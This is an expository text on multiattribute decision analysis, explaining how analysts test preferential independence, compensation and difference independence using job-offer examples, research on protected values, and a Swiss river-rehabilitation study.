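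Morton's chapter uses a related test, the Reidemeister condition, in which three indifferences should imply a fourth. Suppose a buyer finds 600 square feet at £130,000 as good as 500 at £120,000, and 600 square feet at £200,000 as good as 500 at £195,000. Then saving £10,000 on the cheaper house is worth as much as saving £5,000 on the more expensive one, since each makes up for the same 100 square feet. If the buyer also finds 800 square feet at £130,000 as good as 650 at £120,000, the condition requires that 800 at £200,000 be as good as 650 at £195,000. This test takes one more indifference question than the Thomsen condition.

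One version, which Harvey describes and also credits to Debreu, uses midpoints. An analyst asks a job seeker earning €40,000 with a 30-minute journey what salary would make up for a 60-minute one. If the answer is €46,000, the analyst asks the same question starting from €46,000. If the answer is now €54,000, then €46,000 is halfway in value between €40,000 and €54,000. The analyst then looks for another increase in journey time, perhaps from 75 to 100 minutes, that the rise from €40,000 to €46,000 exactly makes up for. The rise from €46,000 to €54,000 should make up for the same increase. These questions take more work, but the answers also help to build the salary scale, on which €46,000 should score halfway between €40,000 and €54,000.

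Analysts should include a level of zero in these tests if zero is possible. Morton's example is the quality-adjusted life year, a measure in health economics that multiplies the length of a life by its quality. He notes that a sum can't replace the product, because an extension of zero length is worthless however good the person's health. For lengths above zero, logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the preferences would pass every Thomsen test. To detect this, the analyst would have to ask whether better health improves an extension of zero length.

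### The checks at Woodward-Clyde

Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, reports how he and Nair checked preferential independence for the objectives of Woodward-Clyde, then a group of engineering and environmental consulting firms. The company's planning committee had drawn up twelve attributes in 1972, scored and weighted each one, and added the results, assuming that adding was appropriate. The committee had also estimated the scores for each attribute separately, without using trade-offs. As Dyer argues in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), this assumes more than preferential independence, because the scores then have to reflect strength of preference.

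Keeney and Nair, a vice-president of one of the firms, first went through pairs of attributes using Nair's preferences. Nair later assessed other committee members. Independence seemed a fair assumption in most cases, but Keeney describes three problems.

One attribute was the company's ability to attract investment from its shareholders, all of whom were senior staff. The committee had measured this by the shares that staff asked to buy, relative to fees. While examining the pairs that included this attribute, the members agreed that it was redundant under the company's current policy, so they dropped it. Retained earnings already covered whether staff would want to invest, and base and incentive pay covered whether they could afford to. A question in which share requests rise while pay and earnings stay the same is hard to interpret.

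Keeney and Nair found another problem when they considered improving the list by splitting base pay into three attributes, one for senior principals, one for junior principals and associates, and one for candidates for associate. They tested whether the candidates' pay and retained earnings were preferentially independent of the other groups' pay. If the principals and associates were getting large raises, it seemed reasonable to give up more retained earnings to bring the candidates up to a comparable level, but if the others were getting small raises, the same raise for the candidates was worth less. The pair failed the test because fairness made the trade-off depend on what the others received.

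The three pay attributes passed when Keeney and Nair tested them only against each other, with everything outside pay fixed. The job seeker's preferences follow the same pattern, with travel and office days independent of salary although neither can be traded against salary at a constant rate. Keeney and Nair could have built a separate additive score for pay from the three groups, but they went back to a single attribute for base pay because it was simpler and they thought the committee members could keep fairness in mind when using it. The drawback is that two policies with the same overall raise get the same score, even if one gives the candidates nothing, unless the person answering remembers to object.

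The remaining problem was that base pay and incentive pay serve partly the same purpose, so the pair of incentive pay and retained earnings was not exactly independent of base pay. Keeney thought the overlap was small, since base pay rewards competent normal work and incentive pay rewards effort beyond it. After considerable checking, he and his colleagues accepted independence as a reasonable approximation. He gives no figures for how much the trade-off between incentive pay and retained earnings changed with base pay, so a reader can't judge how good the approximation was. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, a survey from a month later, Keeney (1975) defends the general practice, saying that assuming the conditions may work well even where they don't hold precisely over the whole range of every attribute.

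Two further changes made the questions easier to answer. The committee merged two attributes about the retirement plan because both seemed to serve the same objective. Its measures for spending on relevant experience and for professional development would have counted some of the same money, so it removed that money from the professional development measure.

The levels used in the questions also had to be chosen carefully. One attribute was the average number of degrees per professional, where 1 meant that everyone had only a bachelor's degree and 3 that everyone had a doctorate. Nair thought 2.1 was best and 1.5 and 2.5 about equally bad, so a "good" level for the test lay in the middle of the range. He and Keeney had planned to use a range of 1 to 3, but narrowed it to 1.5 to 2.5 because a firm near either extreme could not have resembled the existing one.

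The final list had ten attributes. Nair judged that every pair was preferentially independent of the rest within the stated ranges, and the other committee members provisionally agreed. This made the later questions simpler, so to compare the weights of retained earnings and the retirement plan, Keeney could ask Nair to imagine all the other attributes "fixed at convenient levels", without specifying the levels. Nair answered that retained earnings of 3% of fees, with no growth in the retirement plan, were as good as 30% growth in the plan with no retained earnings.

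### Can the analyst simply ask?

The general question in step 5 could replace the first four steps and take far less work. With ten attributes and nine pairs to check, the analyst asks nine general questions, whereas testing each pair from two starting points takes 18 indifference questions and 18 choice questions. If the analyst changes the eight remaining attributes one at a time, the number of choice questions rises to 144.

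Asking directly is quicker but has its own difficulties. Many people who are asked "Does it matter how many office days there are?" will consider whether they care about office days, and most do. The analyst wants to know whether the number of days changes what a shorter journey is worth to them. Even someone who understands this has to search their memory for exceptions. A person who has only ever worked five days a week in an office may sincerely say that the number of days makes no difference, then find that it does when choosing between two jobs that require one office day a week.

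Keeney and Nair relied on the general question only after their team had answered a series of specific ones. The team already knew the concepts of independence, which helped them understand the questions. But they also knew which answers would allow a simple formula, and they were answering their own questions, so this was an easier test than questioning an outside client would have been.

People can answer specific questions without training in the theory. Keeney recalls in the survey that he assessed the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance shortages against blood that went out of date. She had a liberal arts degree and no formal scientific training, but he felt the assessment went very smoothly, even though it included questions about gambles.

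Repeated questions can also miss a dependence, because they cover only the levels the analyst thought to try, and because a person who remembers saying €44,000 may repeat the figure to seem consistent. To make such repetition less likely, the analyst can put unrelated questions between the repeated ones, or ask for a choice instead of a figure the second time.

The general question can also bring out reasons, which a broken tie doesn't supply. At Woodward-Clyde, the reason for the failure was fairness between groups of staff, and knowing that helped Keeney and Nair decide how to respond. An analyst can draw out reasons by asking for exceptions instead of agreement: "You would want €6,000 more for the extra hour of travel. Can you describe a job where you would want much more than that, or much less?" The job seeker might reply that €6,000 would be too much for a job with only one office day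 a week. The analyst can then return to steps 2 and 3 and ask about that job.

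## Which questions show whether a person accepts compensation?

Adding scores also requires compensation, meaning that a large enough gain on one attribute can fully make up for a loss on another. A person may accept compensation without having independent preferences, and the reverse is also possible, so an analyst needs separate questions to test for compensation.

### Four ways to rank the same jobs

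A job pays €50,000 and requires one hour of travel per office day. The table gives the salary at which each of four people would find the job as good as before if the travel time rose to two hours.

| How the person ranks jobs | Salary needed with one office day | Salary needed with five office days | Independence | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes €6,000 off the salary for a second hour of travel and €1,000 for each office day | €56,000 | €56,000 | yes | yes |
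| Prefers the shorter journey, then the higher salary, then fewer office days | none is enough | none is enough | yes | no |
| Takes €1,200 off the salary for each weekly hour of travel | €51,200 | €56,000 | no | yes |
| Judges a job by its lowest score | none is enough | €50,000 | no | no |

The person in the bottom row gives €50,000 a score of 25 out of 100. One hour of travel scores 60 and two hours 20, while one office day scores 100 and five days 10. With one office day, the second hour of travel reduces the lowest score from 25 to 20, and no salary can raise it again. With five office days, the lowest score is 10 either way, so the longer journey makes no difference. Changing the number of office days never reverses this person's preferences, but it turns some of them into ties, which violates the strict definition of independence.

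### People who are never indifferent

Lexicographic ranking means always deciding by one attribute and using the next only to break ties, as in the order of words in a dictionary. To somebody who follows it strictly, two jobs are equally good only if they match on every attribute. An indifference question therefore has no answer, and the usual test for preferential independence can't begin because it starts from a tie. The person may name a figure anyway out of politeness, and the analyst would then rely on a tie that doesn't exist. Choice questions still work, since the analyst can check whether the person picks the shorter journey whatever the number of office days. Debreu proved that when the attributes vary continuously, no standard utility function, including a weighted sum, can represent the ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* record.

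Lexicographic ranking is one type of noncompensatory preference. In *Noncompensatory Preferences*, Fishburn (1976) calls preferences noncompensatory if the choice between two options depends only on which attributes favour each option. The size of a difference has no effect, so a salary advantage of €1,000 counts for as much as one of €30,000. This definition implies that each single attribute is preferentially independent. Fishburn treats this independence as a secondary feature, because people who accept compensation often have independent preferences too.

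Somebody who takes whichever job is better on more attributes also fits the definition, but their preferences may be circular. Suppose such a person dislikes office days and compares three jobs. Job X pays €60,000 with a 60-minute journey and five office days, job Y pays €55,000 with a 90-minute journey and one office day, and job Z pays €50,000 with a 30-minute journey and three office days. They would choose X over Y for its salary and journey, Y over Z for its salary and office days, and Z over X for its journey and office days.

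Fishburn proved that such preferences must be lexicographic if they form a consistent ranking and the person ranks at least three levels of each attribute one above another. The main step is to show that ties are impossible. Suppose salary and travel were equally important to a person who ignores the size of differences. A job with €60,000 and 90 minutes of travel would tie with one offering €50,000 and 30 minutes, since each is better on one attribute. It would also tie with one offering €40,000 and 60 minutes, for the same reason. The jobs at €50,000 and €40,000 would then have to tie, but the first has both the higher salary and the shorter journey.

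Fishburn thought noncompensatory preferences were probably much less common than compensatory ones. In *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM*, Bouyssou (1986) proposed four variants of the definition that differ in how they treat attributes on which the options are equal. He apparently hoped to arrange methods of combining scores on a scale from less to more compensatory, but a reviewer judged that he was far from reaching that goal.

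Many people who refuse a trade don't fit Fishburn's definition of noncompensatory preferences. Someone who judges a job by its lowest score cares how low that score is, and someone who won't travel for more than 90 minutes may trade freely below that limit. Asking about particular losses is therefore more useful than sorting people into types.

### The questions in order

For salary and travel, an analyst could ask the following, with office days the same in both jobs.

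1. "Job A pays €50,000 and has a 30-minute journey. Job B has a 60-minute journey. What would job B have to pay for you to find the two equally good?"
2. If the person names no figure, or an absurd one: "Suppose job B paid €80,000, the most that any of these employers would pay. Which job would you take?"
3. "Now suppose job A has a 90-minute journey and job B a 120-minute one. What would job B have to pay?"

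A person who gives a believable figure at step 1 accepts compensation for that loss. A person who takes job B at step 2 also accepts compensation but had trouble naming a figure, and the analyst can lower the salary until the person finds the two jobs about equally attractive.

If the person still takes job A, the analyst can't conclude that they refuse to trade, because €30,000 may be too little. The buyer in Morton's house example accepts compensation throughout, but price has the largest weight, so no other single improvement would make up for the price rising from the lowest on offer to the highest, though improvements in closeness and size together would. The analyst should therefore try a smaller loss, such as five more minutes of travel, or a gain on two attributes at once. Someone who refuses on principle will turn these down as well.

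The opposite error is also possible, since with few levels a weighted sum can produce the same choices as a refusal to trade. Ding, Hauser and colleagues (2010) point out in *Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules* that an additive model ranks lexicographically if its points run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With three features worth 4, 2 and 1 points, an option with only the first beats one with both of the others. A model can therefore fit all of a person's choices without showing whether they would ever accept a trade.

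In step 3 the analyst looks for a minimum standard, a level below which no gain elsewhere is enough. A job seeker might want €5,000 more salary to travel 60 minutes instead of 30, and another €8,000 to travel 90, but refuse to travel 120 minutes at any salary. An additive model can fit the rising amounts if its travel score falls faster as the journey gets longer, but it can't fit the refusal. The analyst then tries 100 and 110 minutes to find where the refusal begins. The job seeker may be a parent who would miss the nursery's closing time with any journey over 100 minutes. If this parent regards all jobs beyond that limit as equally impossible, salary no longer matters among them, so it also fails the strict test of independence. The limit may depend on another attribute, such as the number of office days, because a grandparent could collect the child if there were only one a week.

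The analyst should also reverse the roles of the attributes. This parent might accept a longer journey for more money but, because of a mortgage, refuse any salary below €50,000, however short the journey. PACMAN, the method set out in *Passive and Active Compensability Multicriteria ANalysis* (1998), relies only on what the person says about compensation. In the version analysed in *Multicriteria compensability analysis* (2001), the analyst records the answers for each ordered pair of criteria, in which one criterion compensates for the other. Three attributes make six ordered pairs and ten make 90, so with a long list it makes sense to concentrate on the attributes where a refusal seems likely.

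### What a refusal can mean

Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, writes that some people refuse these questions because they feel they lack the information to answer responsibly. Others take offence, either because they think elected officials should decide or because the question seems to violate something sacred, such as children's health. Some don't refuse openly but give a meaningless answer, such as the same figure however large the harm.

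Suppose the job seeker refuses a longer commute at any salary, and refuses any job at a clothing company whose suppliers employ ten-year-olds. The analyst can ask further questions about each refusal.

| Possible reason | Follow-up question | Answer that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The range is too narrow | "Would any salary be enough, even one that nobody here would pay? What about a journey only five minutes longer?" | A higher figure, or a price for the five minutes |
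| The person doesn't believe the scenario | "What do you imagine job B is like?" | Details the description left out, such as long evenings |
| The person dislikes the question | "Would you rather choose between two jobs than name a price? Should somebody else decide this?" | A ready choice between two jobs, or the name of whoever should decide |
| There is a moral limit | "Would it still be wrong if far fewer children were involved, or if your taking the job reduced the number?" | "It would be wrong whatever the benefit" |

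The moral question is best asked last, because someone who has just defended a principle may find it hard to admit that the salary was too low. Gregory recommends getting people's permission to use such techniques and addressing their concerns openly, which seems especially important when the question itself caused the offence.

If the person doesn't believe the scenario, the analyst can improve the description, for example by stating that both jobs end at five o'clock. If the person still expects long evenings at work, the analyst can list free time as a separate attribute.

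### How firm are protected values?

Psychologists have studied the moral refusals most closely. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) use the title term for values that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. They proposed that such values come from rules about actions, and that people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. If so, the amount of harm should matter little to people, and they should feel a moral obligation, get angry at the thought of a trade, and tend to deny that one is needed.

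One of their test questions, which Lim and Baron repeat, distinguishes objections based on rules from objections based on results. The person can buy the last share, on special offer, in a company that does something they object to. If they don't buy it, somebody else will, and the share price will stay the same. Buying the share therefore doesn't affect the harm, so anyone who calls it wrong objects to taking part. An analyst who describes jobs only by their results would leave this objection out.

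Lim and Baron gave questionnaires to 58 students in Malaysia, 90 in Singapore and 66 in the United States and found the predicted properties in all three countries. Neither posturing nor simple strength of feeling seemed to explain the refusals.

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven experiments that tested whether people would maintain the refusals when questioned further. In one, Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as felling an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by young children. In 57% of their answers, the students said that no benefit could justify the action. When asked to think of a benefit that would, they did so for 53% of those answers, but only about 10% of the refusals changed as a result.

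In a later experiment with 63 people, some participants looked for exceptions to only four of eight actions, and the other four served as a control. The share of refusals fell from 48% to 34% on the first four and barely changed on the control actions (46% before, 47% after), so looking for exceptions to one rule didn't weaken the others. Most of the exceptions traded like for like, such as giving up some lives to save more. An analyst who has offered only money should therefore try a gain of the same kind as the loss.

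People who refuse to give up a protected value for money may still accept giving it up for another protected value. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes. When participants had refused to cut either programme for money, they said in 66% of cases that neither cut would be immoral. In 23% of cases they said that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% for programmes they had been willing to cut.

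People refused much less often when the probability of harm was small. Forty-nine people judged whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat with benefits such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species. The table shows how often participants would approve the wheat when the benefit was certain. The right-hand column covers cases where they had said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or not even then.

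| Chance of harm | Approved, no protected value | Approved, protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

If a loss were infinitely bad, a one-in-ten-million chance of it would be infinitely bad too, so a person who held that view about death would refuse to cross a street for any amount of money. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. People may treat one in ten million as zero, so Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. Approval fell as the number rose, by about as much for protected values as for others. At the lowest probability and a single occurrence, people who had said they would allow no chance of harm accepted the risk more than half the time.

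The order of the questions also affected the answers. Participants who rated specific risks before stating their principles accepted 36% of the actions that violated a protected value, compared with 18% for those who stated their principles first. An analyst who opens by asking "Is there anything you would never accept?" may therefore cause some of the refusals.

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". They suggest measuring trade-offs with small amounts and extrapolating to large ones, but they leave open whether people would accept the extrapolation. I would add that participants give up nothing when they answer, and that they may take a request to think again as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

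### When to take a refusal at face value

In the experiment with 63 people, participants kept 34 of the 51 refusals that the experimenters had asked them to reconsider. In about half of those 34 cases, they kept the rule even though they had thought of an exception. That can be reasonable. Baron and Leshner mention the utilitarian argument that people should follow a rule without exception when they are bad at recognising the real exceptions. They give the example of terrorists, who usually believe that their cause justifies terrorism.

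Protected values may also be steadier than ordinary preferences. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing effects* reports that describing the same outcomes in different words didn't change the choices of people with strong protected values, while people with few protected values showed clear framing effects. If steadiness under rewording is a sign of a real preference, refusals to accept compensation are better evidence of real preferences than many of the answers that accept it.

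The finding that people with protected values ignore quantity is less secure than it first seemed. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compared two methods of assessing preferences and reproduced the earlier result with only one of them. Experimental results also conflict on whether these values mainly forbid harmful acts or also demand helpful ones. *Protected values and omission bias* reports, in three experiments, a particularly strong bias against harmful acts over harmful omissions, whereas the framing study linked protected values more to duties to act. An analyst can ask about the same loss once as something the person does and once as something they let happen. If the person refuses only one version, the rule concerns the act, and they may still be willing to trade the outcome.

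How much a refusal matters depends on whose decision it is. Somebody choosing a job can drop every offer that breaks the rule, and an additive model may work well for the rest. In a public decision, where an analyst averages what people would pay, a single infinite answer outweighs all the others, as Baron and Leshner point out, so they have good reason to press people further. But the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom they quote, objects to cost-benefit analysis because it leaves no room for higher goods that people refuse to trade against lower ones. Somebody who holds that view has understood the question and answered it, so I don't think an analyst should keep asking until they give a number.

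### Rules that people state themselves

Consumers often mention limits without prompting. Ding and colleagues asked 143 students in Hong Kong to write an e-mail telling a friend which mobile phone to choose for them. One student wanted a three-megapixel camera but would accept two, and ruled out every colour except silver and black. The students had a 1-in-30 chance of winning a phone plus cash, and agents might pick the phone by following the students' instructions, so the students had a reason to state their rules accurately.

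Most students refused some trades, but almost none refused all of them. In their instructions, 78.3% combined rules that eliminate phones with preferences that allow trades, 21.0% stated only preferences that allow trades, and one student gave only elimination rules. The most common reasons for ruling out a phone were a low camera resolution (31.5%) and the colour pink (29.4%).

The researchers then tested how well the e-mails predicted which of 32 new phones each student would consider buying, both on the same day and three weeks later. Students considered about nine phones on average, so predicting that they would consider none would be right 71% of the time. On a measure that corrects for this, the e-mails predicted about as well as the best statistical models fitted to the students' earlier answers, and better than a list of rules in a fixed format. Predictions were worse when they used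 the eliminations but not the stated preferences.

In a second study, 204 students at a US university did the same for cars. The cars' features had 53 levels in all, and the students had a chance of winning a car worth up to $40,000. Predictions from the e-mails were more accurate than those from an additive model or from Casemap, an established questionnaire that asks people directly about unacceptable levels and importance. The additive model was at a disadvantage because nobody can judge enough cars for that many scores to be estimated well.

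Both studies predicted which products people would consider, a stage at which they may rule some out to save effort. Ding and colleagues cite earlier research in which noncompensatory rules fitted between half and two thirds of respondents better than compensatory ones, and a larger share when there were more products to judge. Other studies had found that people often chose products with features they had called unacceptable. A student who rules out pink phones when there are 32 to look through might accept one that was better in every other way and cost half as much. An analyst can ask about such a phone before recording a stated limit as a refusal to trade.

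People may also need practice before they can state their rules. In *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, Hauser, Dong and Ding (2013) compared people's stated preferences for cars and phones with what the same people would consider one to three weeks later. They argue that open conversations and interviews depend on consumers first doing a task that makes them reflect on what they want. For the job offers, the analyst could start with a few choices between complete offers before asking whether there is any journey the person would never accept.

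## Does a preference for balanced outcomes rule out adding scores?

Someone who accepts compensation may still prefer balanced options. Suppose a job seeker scores a salary of €40,000 at 0, €60,000 at 0.5 and €80,000 at 1. A two-hour commute scores 0, a one-hour commute 0.5 and a twenty-minute commute 1, and salary and commute have equal weights. Job A pays €80,000 with a two-hour commute, and job B pays €60,000 with a one-hour commute. A weighted sum gives both jobs 0.5, but many people would take job B.

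The question is a quick check on an additive model because it needs only one comparison. It works only if the person has already confirmed the weights, here by judging €80,000 with two hours to be as good as €40,000 with twenty minutes. With unequal weights, the balanced job has to change. If salary had a weight of 0.7, job A would total 0.7, so the balanced job would need to score 0.7 on both attributes.

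A person who takes job B doesn't rank jobs by the sum of these scores. But this choice doesn't show that the person's preferences are dependent, which would rule out any sum of scores.

### One ranking, two formulas

Let a be the salary score and b the journey score, and suppose the person ranks jobs by (1 + 4a)(1 + 4b). Job A gets 5 × 1 = 5 and job B gets 3 × 3 = 9, so the person prefers the more balanced job B. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking, as with Bergstrom's value function earlier. The same ranking therefore comes from log(1 + 4a) + log(1 + 4b), which is an additive model with different scores. Dividing each term by log 5 puts the new scores back on a scale from 0 to 1, and the old score of 0.5 becomes 0.68.

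The table adds two more jobs. The equal weights don't affect the order, so it omits them.

| Job | a | b | (1 + 4a)(1 + 4b) | Sum of old scores | Sum of new scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 7 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.75 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.29 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 1.0 | 1.37 |

Adding the old scores ranks job C first, although the person prefers both D and B to it. Adding the new scores gives the person's ranking. The analyst's mistake was to score €60,000 and the one-hour journey at 0.5 each, when adding scores requires 0.68 for each.

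Preferential independence holds too. If the person also cares about office days, with score c, they might rank jobs by (1 + 4a)(1 + 4b)(1 + 4c). When two jobs have the same office days, changing that shared level multiplies both totals by the same number, so the better job stays better. The same holds for the other two pairs of attributes.

Other people would also take job B, but for reasons that break independence. For example, the person in the last section who judges a job by its lowest score gives A a 0 and B a 0.5. A single answer to the balanced question doesn't show whether someone judges jobs this way or multiplies.

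A tie between A and B doesn't establish independence either. Somebody who ranks jobs by a + b + c + abc finds them equally good when c is 0 but prefers B when c is 1, because A is then worth 2 and B is worth 2.25. To detect this, the analyst has to repeat the balanced question with different office days, which makes it the usual independence test for a pair of attributes.

People sometimes prefer a lopsided option to a balanced one. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (Engel and Wellman, 2014) describes a company that buys hard drives and might treat a strong warranty as a good substitute for high reliability. The company may prefer a drive with the best warranty and the worst reliability to one that is middling on both. If a and b are the warranty and reliability scores, from 0 to 1, it could rank drives by a + b − 0.5ab, which gives 1 to the lopsided drive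 and 0.875 to one that scores 0.5 on both. This ranking is also additive, because it is the same as ranking by −log(1 − 0.5a) − log(1 − 0.5b).

The meaning of the answer depends on how the analyst obtained the scores. The midpoint method described earlier derives them from trade-offs with another attribute. If the person's preferences are additive, that method gives €60,000 a score of 0.5 only if jobs A and B are equally good. With scores obtained this way, a clear preference for B would mean that the person made a mistake or that their preferences aren't additive. But most analysts get their scores in another way.

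### Scores as strengths of preference

Morton suggests a story for scoring the location of a house. The buyer imagines living in zone C and waking up to find that the house has moved to zone A, then imagines that it has moved to zone B instead. If the move to B would bring two thirds as much happiness as the move to A, zone B scores 67. The analyst can check this score by asking whether moving from C to B would bring twice as much happiness as moving from B to A.

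The buyer judges strength of preference, meaning how much better one level is than another, without having to think about price or size. Analysts call a value function measurable if it correctly represents both the ranking of the options and the sizes of the differences between them. In Smith and Dyer's example, a young doctor scores San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. If these scores are measurable, moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago.

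Adding scores obtained one attribute at a time requires a further condition, difference independence, which Dyer and Sarin set out in 1979 in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*. An attribute is difference independent of the others if an improvement on it is equally large whatever their levels. In symbols, going from (y, z) to (x, z) must be as big an improvement as going from (y, z′) to (x, z′), for every z and z′.

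For the job offers, the analyst could ask:

"One job pays €45,000 and another pays €75,000. The commute for each falls from two hours to one. Is one of these improvements bigger, or are they the same size?"

The question compares improvements, whereas the tests for preferential independence compare jobs. It also makes sense with only two attributes.

Suppose the product (1 + 4a)(1 + 4b) measures the first person's strength of preference. With the worst salary, raising the journey score from 0 to 1 takes the total from 1 to 5, a gain of 4. With the best salary, it takes the total from 5 to 25, a gain of 20, so difference independence fails. A second person ranks all jobs in the same order, but log(1 + 4a) + log(1 + 4b) measures their strength of preference. The same improvement gains log 5 at either salary, so difference independence holds, and this person would have scored €60,000 at 0.68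 from the start. The two would make the same choices between any two jobs, so only questions about the size of improvements can distinguish them.

Smith and Dyer list three conditions that together make the additive function measurable. The attributes must be mutually preferentially independent. One attribute must be difference independent of the others, and the analyst needs to check this for only one. Finally, strength of preference must agree with preference, so that if job X is better than job Y, and Y is better than job Z, going from Z to X is a bigger improvement than going from Z to Y.

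If all three hold, the analyst can add scores that the person gave separately, and jobs A and B must tie. If the person prefers B, either a condition fails or one of the answers was wrong. If the pairs have already passed their tests, difference independence is the condition most likely to have failed.

A weaker condition, weak difference independence, allows the sizes of improvements to depend on the other attributes, as long as their order from smallest to largest stays the same. The person whose strength of preference follows the product meets this condition. Together with mutual preferential independence, it guarantees that the measurable function is either a sum or a product. Tamura and Hikita (1986), in *On Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions Based on Finite-Order Independence of Structural Difference*, match weak difference independence and the stronger condition with two conditions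 on gambles, which the next section covers.

### Is preferential independence enough?

Smith and Dyer disagreed about this while reviewing published applications, and wrote up their argument as a dialogue. It began with the Air Force model with 134 attributes. Dyer had called its value function measurable. Smith objected that the Air Force analysts never mentioned strength of preference, and asked whether mutual preferential independence wasn't enough to justify adding scores.

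Dyer agreed that it was enough for additive scores to exist. But the analyst still has to find those scores, and he thought that anyone who defines each score on its own, without trading it off against another attribute, is assuming that the function is measurable. The Air Force teams had begun by agreeing on the shape of each score curve, such as straight or S-shaped. If only the ranking of options matters, these shapes have no fixed meaning, because taking logarithms bends a straight line without changing the ranking.

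Smith and Dyer show the error with a person who values a life at q × √l × u, where q is the quality of life (from 0.2 to 1), l is its length in years (up to 50), and u depends on yearly consumption. For lengths above zero, taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

The analyst asks which quality of life lies halfway in value between 0.2 and 1. The person thinks about quality alone and says 0.6, because value rises linearly with quality. If the analyst scores length and consumption in the same way and adds the three scores, the model can rank lives in the wrong order.

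In a correct sum, the halfway point between a quality of life of 0.2 and one of 1 is 0.447. In the midpoint method, the person finds it by choosing a quality of life m so that improving from 0.2 to m is worth as many years as improving from m to 1. Starting from 50 years, this person would give up 40 years for either improvement. Starting from 45 years, they would give up 36, and m would still be 0.447. The person has to work out both m and the number of years given up at once, which Smith and Dyer expect to be very difficult. They know of only one application of the method, and doubt whether its participants thought about the second attribute.

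Smith then suggested using money instead. The doctor could say how much salary she would give up for each city and each level of prestige, and the analyst would add these amounts to the salary on offer. The scores would come from trade-offs, without asking about strength of preference. Dyer replied that this method makes the same assumptions in another form. The price of a city mustn't depend on the prestige of the post, which follows from preferential independence. It mustn't depend on the salary either, which amounts to difference independence. The score for salary must also rise in a straight line, so the method doesn't suit a doctor who would pay more to live in San Francisco the more she earned. In public decisions, the expert on one attribute may have little connection to the people who pay.

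Some economists and decision theorists reject the idea of strength of preference. Smith and Dyer quote Mark Machina, who wrote that if asked to compare two improvements he would respond "by asking what it meant". Smith and Dyer grant that such judgements don't correspond to any choice, real or hypothetical. This makes difference independence harder to test than preferential independence, because no single choice can show that someone is wrong to say two improvements are the same size.

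The balanced question is better used to check strength judgements against a preference than to test preferential independence. When weighted and added, the separately given scores predict a tie between jobs A and B, which the person can confirm or reject by choosing.

In the end, Smith accepted that analysts should confirm difference independence as well as mutual preferential independence. Few do so explicitly. Smith and Dyer name several published applications that justify adding scores by preferential independence alone, and popular programs such as Logical Decisions and Hiview3 assume both conditions. In Dyer's experience, most people are quite willing to compare improvements, even when no money is involved.

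### What six river experts chose

The most detailed evidence on how people want scores combined comes from a Swiss study by Langhans and Lienert (2016), *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*. They interviewed five river ecologists and a hydraulic engineer about how to judge whether a river has recovered after rehabilitation, seeing each expert for two sessions of two to five hours each. Their example was the lower reaches of the Wigger, a 41-kilometre river that engineers have largely confined to a channel.

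The experts arranged their objectives in a hierarchy, with the physical, chemical and biological state of the river at the top and details such as the number of young trout at the bottom. An analyst scores the lowest objectives, combines those scores into one for the objective above, and repeats this up to the top. Langhans and Lienert explained three rules for combining scores, discussed what each implied, and asked the experts to choose one for each branch.

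Suppose a river's fish are in a very bad state (0) and its bottom-dwelling animals, such as insect larvae, are in a very good one (1). With equal weights, the additive rule gives a combined score of 0.5, a medium state. The minimum rule gives 0, the worse of the two scores. The multiplicative rule gives a score in between, because part of the score depends on both groups doing well.

The experts chose the multiplicative rule in 37 of 49 cases (76%) and the additive rule in the other 12. Nobody chose the minimum. In the biological branch, they chose the additive rule for only one of 26 combinations, the densities of two kinds of beetle.

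The experts differed in ways the percentage doesn't show. The engineer added at every level, which accounts for eight of the 12 additive cases, and another was the researchers' own assumption about dams and power stations. The five ecologists made the remaining 40 choices, of which 37 were multiplicative. These 40 choices aren't independent evidence, since an ecologist who liked the multiplicative rule in one branch probably carried it over to the next.

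The engineer chose to add scores because they thought a simple model was better for real projects, being more transparent and harder to manipulate. They knew that adding was mathematically wrong where objectives depended strongly on each other, and considered a mixture of the minimum and additive rules the most promising scientifically. The eight additive choices are therefore evidence of what the engineer would use in practice, but don't show that the engineer's preferences were additive.

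### Two constants with one name

The multiplicative rule needs an extra number for the interaction between objectives. Langhans and Lienert call it the synergy factor and use the letter k for it, but the k in their printed formula behaves differently from the number they asked the experts for. The formula is

V = [(1 + k·w1·v1)(1 + k·w2·v2) ... − 1] / k

With two objectives, this works out to

V = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + k·w1·w2·v1·v2

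As k approaches 0, the last term disappears and the formula becomes a weighted sum. In the interviews, however, the experts picked from four values: 0.25 for a large synergy, 0.5 for a medium one, 0.75 for a small one and 1 for none, which is the additive case. Putting 1 into the formula doesn't give a weighted sum, because two objectives with weights of 0.5, both in their best state, would total 1.25 on a scale that should end at 1.

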